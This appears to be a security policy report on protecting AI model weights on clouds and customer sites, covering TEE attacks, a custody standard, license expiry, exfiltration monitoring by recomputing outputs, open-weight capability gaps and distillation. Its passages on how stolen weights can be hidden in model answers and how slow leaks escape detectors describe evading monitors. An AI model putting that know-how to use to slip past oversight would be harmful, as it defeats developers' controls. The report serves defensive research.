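In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed an attack on the TEEs in current server processors. TEEs offer users privacy and correct results on remote machines they don't control, according to the researchers' project page, *TEE.fail*. The researchers defeated that protection with equipment that cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at around $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, as SecurityWeek notes.

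TEE.fail came weeks after similar work on servers with an older type of memory, including the Battering RAM attack. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reported a different kind of attack, on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, that needed only software.

| Attack | Products affected | Access and cost reported | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | TEEs on servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access, low-cost equipment | Secrets from protected memory |
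| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the two companies' TEEs for whole virtual machines, on servers with DDR5 memory | Physical access, under $1,000 | Encryption keys and, in some cases, the keys that sign attestations |
| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan | Software only | A root secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys |

Attestation keys are the most damaging item on this list, because anyone who holds one may be able to trick a key broker into releasing the key to the weights. TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors, not from Nvidia's GPUs, but could use them to run AI workloads without any TEE protection while still passing Nvidia's checks. Some of these keys came from fully updated machines in good standing, so installing every patch would not have prevented the attack. Nvidia's blueprint for customers' own machines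 relies on the same two technologies, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX.

SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to release a fix for TEE.fail. Both companies exclude physical attacks from the threat model of these products, the list of attacks the products are meant to stop. Nvidia does the same in its blueprint. Cohere's *Security Model* lists attacks that need deep physical access as a remaining risk of its encrypted vault, even though the vault runs in a professional data centre.

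The chip makers can defend this position. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction to AMD's system, points out that in today's clouds the same company usually runs both the data centre and the software that divides up the machines. The system is designed to protect against that company's software administrators, but it assumes the company will not attack the running chips. This makes sense for a large cloud, where many people can log in remotely but far fewer can open a particular server unobserved. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist physical attacks better.

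The defence fails on a customer's premises because it depends on the customer not attacking the chips, and the customer is the party the developer wants to keep out. Without having to break in, the customer's staff can take a server out of service for a week and work on it in private, and no contract term would let the developer detect this.

Better chips could eventually solve the problem, but probably not soon. According to *TEE Anchor*, a fix requires changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor. An older Intel design for personal computers resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. The paper concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026. Even after one arrives, existing servers will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

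### The distance from SL4

RAND's SL4 requires a TEE that protects against physical attacks. The makers of current TEEs say their products don't, so a developer that relies on them cannot meet the requirement wherever it houses the hardware. In a good cloud data centre, guards and vetting partly compensate. RAND also asks for a separate room for the developer's hardware and for guards who don't work for the building's owner. A customer that wants to own and run its machines will probably not welcome either.

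The equipment for the attack costs under $1,000, which is within the budget of RAND's weakest class of attackers, hobbyists working for a few days. Hobbyists lack the skills and the access, so the low price overstates the danger from strangers. But every technician at the customer's site has the access, and it is hard to see how such a site would reach even SL3 against its own staff.

Many customers would still be unlikely to steal a model. A bank that did so could lose its licence and reputation, and it would gain little because it can already use the model. The more plausible danger is that a dishonest employee steals the model, or that a foreign intelligence service gets past the customer's guards. The developer cannot vet the customer's employees and may never learn their names.

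The number of sites makes this harder. A developer may have ten cloud hosts, but a successful on-premises product could have hundreds of customers. Suppose each site has a 0.5 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year, a quarter of the figure used earlier for a cloud host. If the sites are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses the weights that year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5 per cent, for ten sites and about 39 per cent for a hundred.

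A developer can limit the damage from theft by sending customers only models that it has already replaced, which open-weight models may soon match. It can also insist on a locked room with its own guards inside the customer's building, though fewer customers will agree to this. Sending the newest model to machines that customers fully control is difficult to justify on the evidence published so far, unless the developer trusts those customers nearly as much as its own staff.

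### The Weight Custody Manifest

A developer with a hundred such sites would also need a consistent way to state who may decrypt which model, and where. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published an open standard for doing this, called the Weight Custody Manifest. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, as saying that the standard "protects the model from the customer", whereas existing products protect the customer from the model.

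The manifest is a signed document that accompanies the encrypted weights. It identifies the exact model and lists the software versions approved to run it and the evidence the hardware must provide. The Agentic AI Foundation article *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by Siddique, explains that these conditions are signed by both the builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who operates the key service. Either can therefore inspect what both agreed to, and neither can change the terms without the other noticing, provided that the key service accepts only the manifest it already has on record.

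When a protected program requests the key, the broker sends it a single-use challenge. The program's attestation must include the answer to that challenge, so an attacker can't present an old attestation from another machine. The broker also checks whether the relevant certificates have been revoked.

The manifest thus puts a contract into a format that a machine can check and that different developers and customers could share. Anthropic and Irregular's design has the same main parts, but presents them as principles rather than as a specification that two companies could implement in the same way. The standard's tests also cover models derived from other models, which matters to a company that fine-tunes a model and passes the result on.

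OPAQUE says it ran the exchange between program and broker on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers, hosted by Microsoft and Google. It also says that two independent builds of its software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files, which helps outsiders confirm that the program matches its published source. Outsiders have only OPAQUE's account of the hardware run. The servers were also in large companies' data centres, where physical attack is least likely, whereas OPAQUE designed the standard for use in customers' buildings.

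Anyone can try the public demonstration, but it shows much less. It runs the broker and the protected program as one ordinary process, with made-up attestations and a placeholder for the key. Its 91 checks pass, which shows that the rules work as written. In Siddique's own run, the broker released the placeholder to an approved version of the software and refused it to a modified version. The demonstration used no weights and no TEE, and its checks skip the verification of GPU signatures. Siddique describes the result as a self-test rather than an independent certification. A developer would have to repeat the test on the machines it planned to use.

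Two weaknesses remain even if everything works on real hardware. An approved program may still leak the weights, as in Anthropic and Irregular's design. And if an attacker has already taken keys from a chip, the broker cannot distinguish the attacker's signatures from the chip's. OPAQUE acknowledges the second weakness and refers readers to published research on physical attacks.

The manifest therefore helps against a customer that changes the software, moves the model to an unapproved machine or lets an old version keep running, but it does little against one that has broken into its own hardware. A broker could refuse a chip whose key had been reported stolen, but a careful thief would give no one a reason to report it.

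### A sealed module for weights

Since software can't fix this weakness, some researchers want different hardware. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, proposes a secure weight module (SWM), a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the computing that uses them. The SWM develops RAND's earlier idea of a sealed device for SL5. The experts consulted ranked it eighth in importance among their AI security priorities, four places below confidential computing.

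A TEE depends on dozens of other components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. An SWM would have no operating system, no drivers and no general instructions that someone could use to copy data. It would accept a request, run the model and return an answer. Because it would have so few functions, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that the design never releases the weights. Such a proof is impractical for a processor with billions of transistors.

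The module would also respond to tampering. Existing standards for secure devices require some physical protection, but they were not written with the strongest states in mind. An SWM would add sensors that detect an intrusion, circuits that then erase the secrets, and shielding against people who measure its power use or radio emissions. For a model in a customer's building, the most important difference between an SWM and today's TEEs is this defense against physical attacks, which TEE makers exclude from the threats they protect against.

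Several parts of the module do not exist yet.

- *The accelerator.* The hardware security modules that guard cryptographic keys contain fairly simple chips. An SWM needs something close to a full GPU, redesigned to perform only the operations that a finished model requires and to keep the weights in memory separate from the inputs and outputs.
- *The interface.* Cryptographers spent decades working out which requests a key-guarding device can safely answer. Nobody has done the equivalent for AI models, whose answers always reveal something about the weights. The device might have to withhold the model's reasoning and its probabilities for alternative words, or add noise to its answers.
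- *Tamper resistance against leading states.* Firms in the field estimate that this needs between 18 months and four years of development.
- *Keys and updates.* Someone has to decide who creates and holds the keys, and how to install new firmware without opening a way in.

*AI Security Priorities* estimates that the complete module is several years from production. Tamper resistance alone would take until mid-2030 on the longest estimate. The proposal aims for a slowdown of less than about 10 per cent, but nobody can test whether the module meets that target until there is a working accelerator.

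Size may be another obstacle, because a module for a frontier model would have to enclose a whole rack of chips, or the designers would have to protect the connections between several modules. Specialisation could also be a problem. An accelerator that performs only the operations of today's models may be unable to run a later design, so a customer's secure device might not run the model the customer wants to buy.

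The interface would also make the product less useful, because it would withhold the visible reasoning that customers use to check a model's answers and the probabilities that application developers use to measure its confidence. Even without these, a customer could collect many answers and train another model to imitate them. The proposal describes this as an open problem that its supporters must solve before the module can deliver its full benefit.

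An SWM is still the only published proposal that directly addresses an owner who attacks the machine. It makes most sense for a few highly sensitive sites, such as defence ministries, which can pay for special hardware and accept a slower or more limited model. A commercial developer that wants to sell to ordinary companies before 2030 will have to use TEEs or keep possession of the machines.

### Withdrawing a model from a machine its owner can unplug

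With an API, a developer can withdraw a model in seconds. On a customer's machine, as on a cloud host, withholding the key does not stop a program that already has it. The customer can also disconnect the machine from the network so that it cannot receive an instruction to stop.

The Weight Custody Manifest requires the protected program to renew its authorisation with a broker at set intervals. If it can't, it must stop answering and erase its key. A program on a disconnected machine can't reach the broker, so it stops without the developer having to send a command or even know that the customer has unplugged the machine.

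For this to work, the program needs a reliable clock that the owner can't set back, and it has to erase the key and the weights from memory. Siddique cautions that a status change in OPAQUE's reference software does not prove that a real machine has erased them. Most importantly, the TEE has to be intact, because if the owner has already copied the weights, only the official copy stops working when the permission expires.

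A developer can therefore fairly dependably revoke an honest customer's access to a model on the customer's own machine, but revocation does not work against someone who has already stolen the weights. The customer is usually honest, though. A developer may want to end access because a customer has stopped paying, the model has a dangerous flaw, or a government has ordered it to, and in each case the customer may never have attacked its own hardware. Makers of ordinary business software rely on expiring licences for similar reasons, although some users get around them.

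The longer a customer's permission to run the model lasts before it must be renewed, the more independence the customer gets. Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days in June 2026. If customers had held encrypted copies with 24-hour permission, every copy would have stopped by the next day. With 30-day permission and renewal dates spread evenly over the month, about 37 per cent of the machines would have had more than 19 days left and could have run throughout, whatever their owners' legal position. If the machines could have renewed daily, each time for a further 30 days, nearly all of them would have lasted.

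A long interval protects customers from a short outage or a brief political dispute, but it also leaves a flawed model in use for weeks after the developer finds the flaw.

The customer's independence also depends on who runs the key service. Under the manifest, this is the custodian, which need not be the developer. A European bank and an American developer could choose a European firm, which would keep renewing the bank's permission as long as the agreed conditions held. This resembles software escrow and would help if the developer went bankrupt. The US government could still try to bind the custodian through the developer's contract or by penalizing the custodian directly. The developer would also have to trust the custodian with the key to its model.

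Many of the customers that most want their own machines can't renew permissions over a network. A defence agency with an isolated system could have someone carry in a new permission on physical media every few months, much as it might receive other updates. If the agency won't accept a model that stops when a delivery is late, the developer has to grant permission without an expiry date. The developer then has no way to make the machine stop, which is roughly OpenAI's position at Los Alamos.

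## Checking a server's output for stolen weights

An attacker who gets past the encryption and controls a server still has to move the weights out of the building. If guards stop anyone from carrying out a drive, the weights have to leave through the network connection that carries the model's answers. A developer can limit how much data crosses that connection and check whether the answers are what the model would have produced.

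### Limits on outbound data

RAND recommended limits on outbound data because weights are much larger than a model's answers. Ryan Greenblatt made the same case in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). If the only cable out of a machine carries at most 100 gigabytes a day, even an attacker with complete control of the machine needs at least ten days to send out a one-terabyte model.

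In May 2025, Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave its internal systems. It wants to lower the permitted rate until even an attacker who has deeply compromised those systems would struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed. Its security systems can also block traffic when the volume looks unusual. To set the limits, Anthropic had to work out how data leaves its systems, which also helped it detect other intrusions. It regards the limits as preparation for isolated networks, in case its models eventually need them.

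A developer can't set the limit below the amount of data its customers need to receive. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues call this the main challenge in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, and they propose compressing the text so that the same answers fit under a lower limit. Greenblatt calculated that a data centre's total output during a model's lifetime could be within a few factors of ten of the model's size. On a busy service, the permitted traffic may therefore be enough to carry a stolen copy. File size also offers less protection than it appears to, because a thief may not need the whole file.

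A limit on the volume of output does not check what the output contains. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed having a second language model read outgoing messages and flag any that were improbable as ordinary text. This would catch weights sent undisguised, but a capable thief could make them look like normal answers.

### Recomputing the answers

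Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a check for that harder case. They assume that an attacker fully controls the inference server, the machine that runs the model, and can change any answer before it leaves. An accomplice outside receives the altered answers as a customer. The defence has three steps:

1. A separate gateway logs every request and answer, along with the versions of the model and software and the seed, a number that determines the random choices the software makes.
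2. A verification server, isolated from the inference server, picks logged answers at random and recomputes them with a trusted copy of the model.
3. The security team investigates if the answers differ too much from the recomputed ones.

The check works because a model's output is largely predictable once the seed is known. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software chooses among them using random numbers generated from the seed. Running the same model with the same prompt and seed should therefore produce the same tokens. An attacker who hides data in an answer has to change some of those tokens.

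Honest servers also occasionally produce tokens other than the expected ones. Computers round their calculations, and the order of those calculations varies with how busy the machine is, so two runs can give slightly different probabilities. In the experiments, this made more than one next token possible at only about 2 per cent of positions. The researchers estimate how likely an honest server was to produce each token, given the seed and allowing for some rounding error, and label the token safe, suspicious or dangerous. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to fit the stolen data into the small amount of variation that honest servers show.

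Checking an answer takes less computing power than writing it. A model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text in a single pass, typically three to ten times as efficiently. The verification server also needs to check only a sample. If 1 per cent of messages carry stolen data, 460 random checks have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For the same chance of including at least 100, the server needs 12,460 checks.

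Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, the largest with 30 billion weights. They used 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. They measured how much honest answers varied and, without trying to steal a model, calculated the most information an undetected attacker could send within that variation.

For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information that could leak to less than 0.5 per cent, which would make theft take at least 200 times as long. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Results were slightly worse with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens.

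The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, for this result, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, or one in 10,000. Both rates are for individual honest tokens wrongly labelled dangerous, not whole answers, so even the lower rate could produce many alarms on a busy service.

If the slowdown holds for frontier models, open-weight models would close most of the gap with a closed model before a thief finished copying it. But frontier models are far larger than the ones tested, and the slowdown depends on how much their untampered answers vary.

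### False alarms and slow leaks

Rinberg and colleagues let each developer decide how much suspicious output should trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, which is to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token. For every model they tested, the rule raised a false alarm within 250 answers on at least 98 per cent of honest streams. It also completely missed the cruder of their two simulated attacks.

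They replaced this rule with one that combines evidence from many answers. The developer first measures how often honest answers disagree with the recomputed ones, especially in ways that rounding is unlikely to explain. A running score starts at 1. When disagreements become more frequent than the honest rate allows, each further disagreement multiplies the score, and each answer without one reduces it. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200.

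When traffic is honest, the updates keep the expected score at or below 1, so the score has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5 per cent) chance of reaching 200, however long the monitoring continues. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5 per cent for errors in measuring the honest rate, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent.

This rule detected an attacker who did not know the seed in every simulated stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and no honest stream set off an alarm. An attacker who knew the seed and leaked data slowly often escaped detection. On Qwen3-32B, the rule caught this attacker at the two faster of three leak speeds, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the 200-fold figure, it caught no leaking streams within 250 answers at any speed.

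This is compatible with the earlier result, which limits how much can leak undetected but does not reduce it to zero. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues think such leaks may be too slow for a whole model but not for small secrets. One such secret is the key to encrypted weights. If a host stores an encrypted copy, a thief there needs only the key, so the size of the weights no longer helps the defender.

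### Routes the check does not cover

The experiment covers only theft through a server's output. Rinberg and colleagues assume that attackers can't use side channels, such as the timing of answers, and can't steal the hardware. Their check also doesn't cover copies of the weights stored elsewhere, including on development machines and in backups. They present it as one defence among several and recommend closing these other routes separately.

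They also tested only the standard way of generating text. Many commercial services speed up their models by having a smaller model draft several tokens for the larger one to accept or reject. Some versions of this technique accept a wider range of tokens, which could let an attacker hide more data in the output. A developer using one of these versions would have to adapt the check and measure again how much could leak.

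### What a host has to provide

To use this defence, a host must meet four main requirements. All traffic has to pass through a controlled boundary, where the gateway blocks any outgoing message that doesn't answer a request. The verification server has to be independent of the machines it checks, and nobody should be able to predict which answers it will select. The server also needs spare computing power and reliable access to prompts, answers and seeds.

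The published tests did not compare hosts, so the assessments below are inferences from these requirements.

| Requirement | Another cloud | Customer's own site | Isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled boundary | Possible if the contract lets the developer control or inspect every exit | Weak, because the customer owns the network | Strong, with few exits to watch |
| Independent checker | The developer can run it at another site | Needs the customer to send logs out or accept a sealed checker | Has to be inside, under a separate team |
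| Spare computing power | Available at a price, if the right chips are free | The customer has to house extra machines | Someone has to install it in advance |
| Access to prompts and answers | Depends on contracts with the host and customers | The customer may refuse | Only people admitted to the network |

This defence survives a move to another cloud better than the others, but the developer can't simply copy its settings. *DiFR*, a companion study (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), compared checks on matching and mixed hardware. Even small deviations were detectable after a few thousand tokens when the checker used the same chips and software as the server. But when the check treated two generations of Nvidia chips as equally acceptable, the smallest deviations in Qwen3-30B-A3B were hard to distinguish from legitimate variation.

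A developer with servers running on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium may therefore need a separate checker for each. Every checker holds another copy of the weights, but it can have a much stricter limit on outbound data than an ordinary server because it only has to report its results.

The developer also has to remeasure the honest rate for each new host, at a time when it is confident that nobody has tampered with the servers. If an intruder is already there, the developer may mistake the intruder's changes for normal variation. It could avoid this by measuring on identical machines of its own.

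A gateway run by the host would offer little protection if the host is the attacker, because the host controls the cables and switches. Anthropic's public list of security measures for its cloud partners does not mention outbound limits, but the list is incomplete, so the contracts may still require them.

Hosts have their own reason to accept checks, because the same method reveals faulty service. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of companies hosting Kimi K2, an open-weight model, in which some companies' versions matched a reference version's use of software tools only 61 to 72 per cent of the time. They also mention a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. A developer that moves a model to a new cloud could use the same system to look for theft and confirm that the model still works properly.

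The defence loses most of its value when the server is on a customer's premises. The answers may never cross a boundary the developer controls, and someone who can open the server doesn't need to hide weights in text. The check could still help an honest customer detect an outside intruder, but the customer would need a second protected machine to run the checker and would have to let the developer see its results.

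An isolated network is the best site for limits on output volume. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues call for hardware that caps the outbound rate, so the cap holds even if nobody notices an attempted theft. They have not yet set the rates. Recomputing answers is also possible there, but only people inside can do it. At Los Alamos, for example, OpenAI would have to rely on the laboratory or on its own researchers with security clearances.

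### Private prompts and answers

The check conflicts with many customers' wish for privacy, because the gateway has to log prompts and answers and the verification server has to reprocess some of them. A law firm whose provider has agreed to keep no records could not accept this without changing the agreement.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under customer pseudonyms that change at regular intervals, and reviewing more closely only if a count passes a set threshold. This protects customers' identities during the counting, but the verification server still has to process what they wrote. Running that server in a TEE could keep its administrators from reading the text.

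End-to-end encryption also makes checking harder, because only the customer and the inference server can read an answer, and the gateway can't confirm that the logged answer is the one the server sent. The checker would have to decrypt the sent message, so the customer would have to trust the checker with the key. Limits on output volume avoid this problem, because a developer can count encrypted bytes without decrypting them.

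## Open-weight models and copied capabilities

Output checks, guards and encryption are worth paying for only while the weights they protect can do things that freely available models cannot. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on general tests. Government testers found a larger gap in hacking.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. The company published the weights later that month, along with some of the software it uses to run models on large clusters, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. At about four bits per weight, the model takes up roughly 1.5 terabytes. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI conceded that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

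Moonshot AI has since released a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release in November. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is Kimi K3 after much more training. Moonshot therefore improved Kimi K3 within about three months without building a new base model. Someone who stole a closed model could try to improve it in the same way.

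*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score and the open-weight model's weights becoming public. At release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model is released, so by 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights were released on 1 December.

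These figures may overstate how capable open-weight models are. Raschka used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which rebuilt another of its indexes in October. 杨 (2026) reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that private tests or tests with hidden answers now determine 60 per cent of the rebuilt index's score. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed model widened from 3 points to 12 with the change. Models can pick up public test questions during training, which raises their scores without making them more capable. But the rebuilt index also gives more weight to long practical tasks, and open-weight models may be worse at those.

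### What the joint assessment found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government testing bodies, used two tests to assess Kimi K3's hacking ability a week after its launch (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The second is a simulated company network with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

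The previous best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the closed models' average score on ExploitBench, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives GLM-5.2's result on full control.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
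| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Full control of the target (the most severe outcome), out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Whole network completed, out of ten attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access and told it to attack. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

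The testers called their results preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is less certain than the other models' ratings because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. Ten attempts is also a very small sample. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would succeed at most once in about 15 per cent of such trials. The score of zero out of 41 is firmer evidence, since a model with a one-in-ten chance on each task would fail them all only about 1 per cent of the time.

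The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas customers get those models with the safeguards on. A criminal may therefore get more help from a weaker open-weight model that agrees than from a closed model that refuses. But a thief who had the closed model's weights could remove the safeguards and get close to the ability the testers measured, including full control in about half the tasks. Judging by these tests, keeping the weights secret was still keeping that ability out of criminals' reach in July 2026.

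### How long the lead lasts

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the best published estimate of the delay. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks, and found that they performed about as well as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. In most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

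The estimate may not hold for the newest abilities, because it compares open-weight models with closed ones from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its result does not predict when open-weight models will match them. Kimi K3 came out three months later and was still far behind the best closed models.

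Moonshot then deliberately limited the hacking ability of its next model, K3.1 Pro, by removing material about hacking from its training, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On the company's own test, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5 per cent. K3.1 Pro therefore failed twice as often as that version, but it still did better than Kimi K3.

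Leaving out training material should be harder to reverse than teaching a model to refuse. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training from an older Meta model for less than $200. Restoring what Moonshot left out would require teaching the model new skills, which takes suitable data and, for a model of this size, far more computing power. Moonshot cannot prevent or detect such attempts.

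Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Closed models set that frontier, so as they improve, the policy allows Moonshot to publish more dangerous models some months later.

AISI treats the delay as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a comparable tool. The value of the delay depends on how fast defenders work, and if they do nothing, it postpones the harm without reducing it. If they fix 10 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed 27 per cent of the original flaws after three months and 52 per cent after seven.

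AISI points out that these figures apply only to hacking. Software makers can fix a flaw in days, but a country might need years to prepare for a new biological weapon. In that case, a lead of a few months would not help much with preparation, although each month without an attack would still be valuable.

The lead is probably longer for models that developers have not released. Raschka counts only models available to the public and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A thief who took the weights of a model already on sale in late 2026 would gain about three months in general ability and perhaps more in hacking, but the weights of an unreleased model would be worth more.

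### Distillation

A rival can also learn from a closed model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model to imitate another model's answers, which Lawfare describes as a cheap way to improve a less capable model. The rival only needs to be able to send requests and read the replies, as any customer can. The resulting model has different weights and reproduces only the abilities that appear in the collected answers.

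Securing the hosts does not prevent distillation. Confidential computing hides the weights from the machine's operator but still delivers the answers to whoever requested them. The recomputation check flags answers that the model would not have produced, but in distillation every answer is genuine. Limits on outbound data don't help either, because a billion tokens of text take up only about four gigabytes and are sent to the buyer as part of an ordinary sale.

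On 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024 from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said it had made development much faster and cheaper. They also thought the Chinese government probably knew.

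When the White House made a similar charge in April, accusing mainly Chinese groups of distillation, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

It is hard to say how much of Kimi K3's capability comes from copied answers. Moonshot says that changes in design and training methods made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 in its use of computing power. That could be true even if the agencies are right, since a company can improve its own methods and also copy others' answers.

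The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain Kimi K3's poor results in hacking. One plausible reason is that the public versions of American models refuse many hacking requests, so a developer copying them would collect few good examples. If so, a closed model's safeguards both restrain its users and keep its most dangerous abilities out of the answers that rivals learn from. However, Anthropic argues that models built through large-scale distillation are unlikely to keep those safeguards, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

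Better detection could slow the copying. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as developers get better at detecting distillation. There is little sign of this so far. Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days in July to 64 in November, though two models from one company are too few to show a trend, and the September warning may have come too late to affect the November model.

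Detecting attempts to copy a model's capabilities through its answers depends on the developer seeing how customers use the model, which portability can make harder. A developer that sells through several clouds needs each of them to help identify suspicious customers. If a closed model runs on a customer's own machines and the developer can't see the requests, the customer could collect answers for years without anyone noticing, even if the weights stay secure.

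### Why American companies choose Chinese models

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

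The open-weight models were cheaper to use in AISI's tests. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and a company running the weights on its own machines would have different costs.

The adoption of Chinese models is the best evidence for an argument against strict containment. The argument is that if closed developers refuse to let customers hold their models, customers who want that control will choose open-weight ones, which no one can monitor or withdraw. Containment would then protect closed models but put more AI beyond anyone's control. The developers of open-weight models would also gain users and influence, which would help them build stronger models. An expert quoted in Scientific American's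 *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* thinks the leading American developers risk losing ground if Chinese models are the easiest to adopt.

The House chairs' reasons only partly fit this argument. A closed model delivered in encrypted form to a customer's own machines would still cost whatever its developer charged, and the customer could not open it or freely alter it. This kind of portability would attract customers who worry most about privacy or losing access, including governments that keep open-weight models as insurance, but it would not win back a start-up that wants a cheap model it can retrain.

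American open-weight models such as Ergo would suit the start-up better and would address the chairs' worry about dependence on China. They would not help non-proliferation, because a published model cannot be recalled, whether it is American or Chinese.

The number of honest companies using a published model also has little effect on proliferation. When DoorDash installs a Chinese model, terrorists gain no new access, because the weights were already available to everyone. Driving customers from closed developers to open-weight ones does slower and less certain harm, by giving open-weight developers money and experience and taking sales from closed developers.

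### Is containment worth its cost?

Containing a model's weights also lets its developer monitor how the model is used. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a spying campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Closed weights did not prevent the attack, but Anthropic detected the campaign because the group was using its service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer could have seen what it was doing.

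Toh and Jain would therefore base access on how dangerous a model is. They would publish the weights of limited models for teaching, allow some stronger models to be open or available to registered users, and keep the most capable ones behind monitored interfaces. They want independent bodies to set the boundaries. A single developer outside such a scheme could undermine it by publishing a model that everyone else has agreed to withhold. China may have its own reasons to take part, at least where hacking is concerned. AsiaOne reported that in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that look for software flaws.

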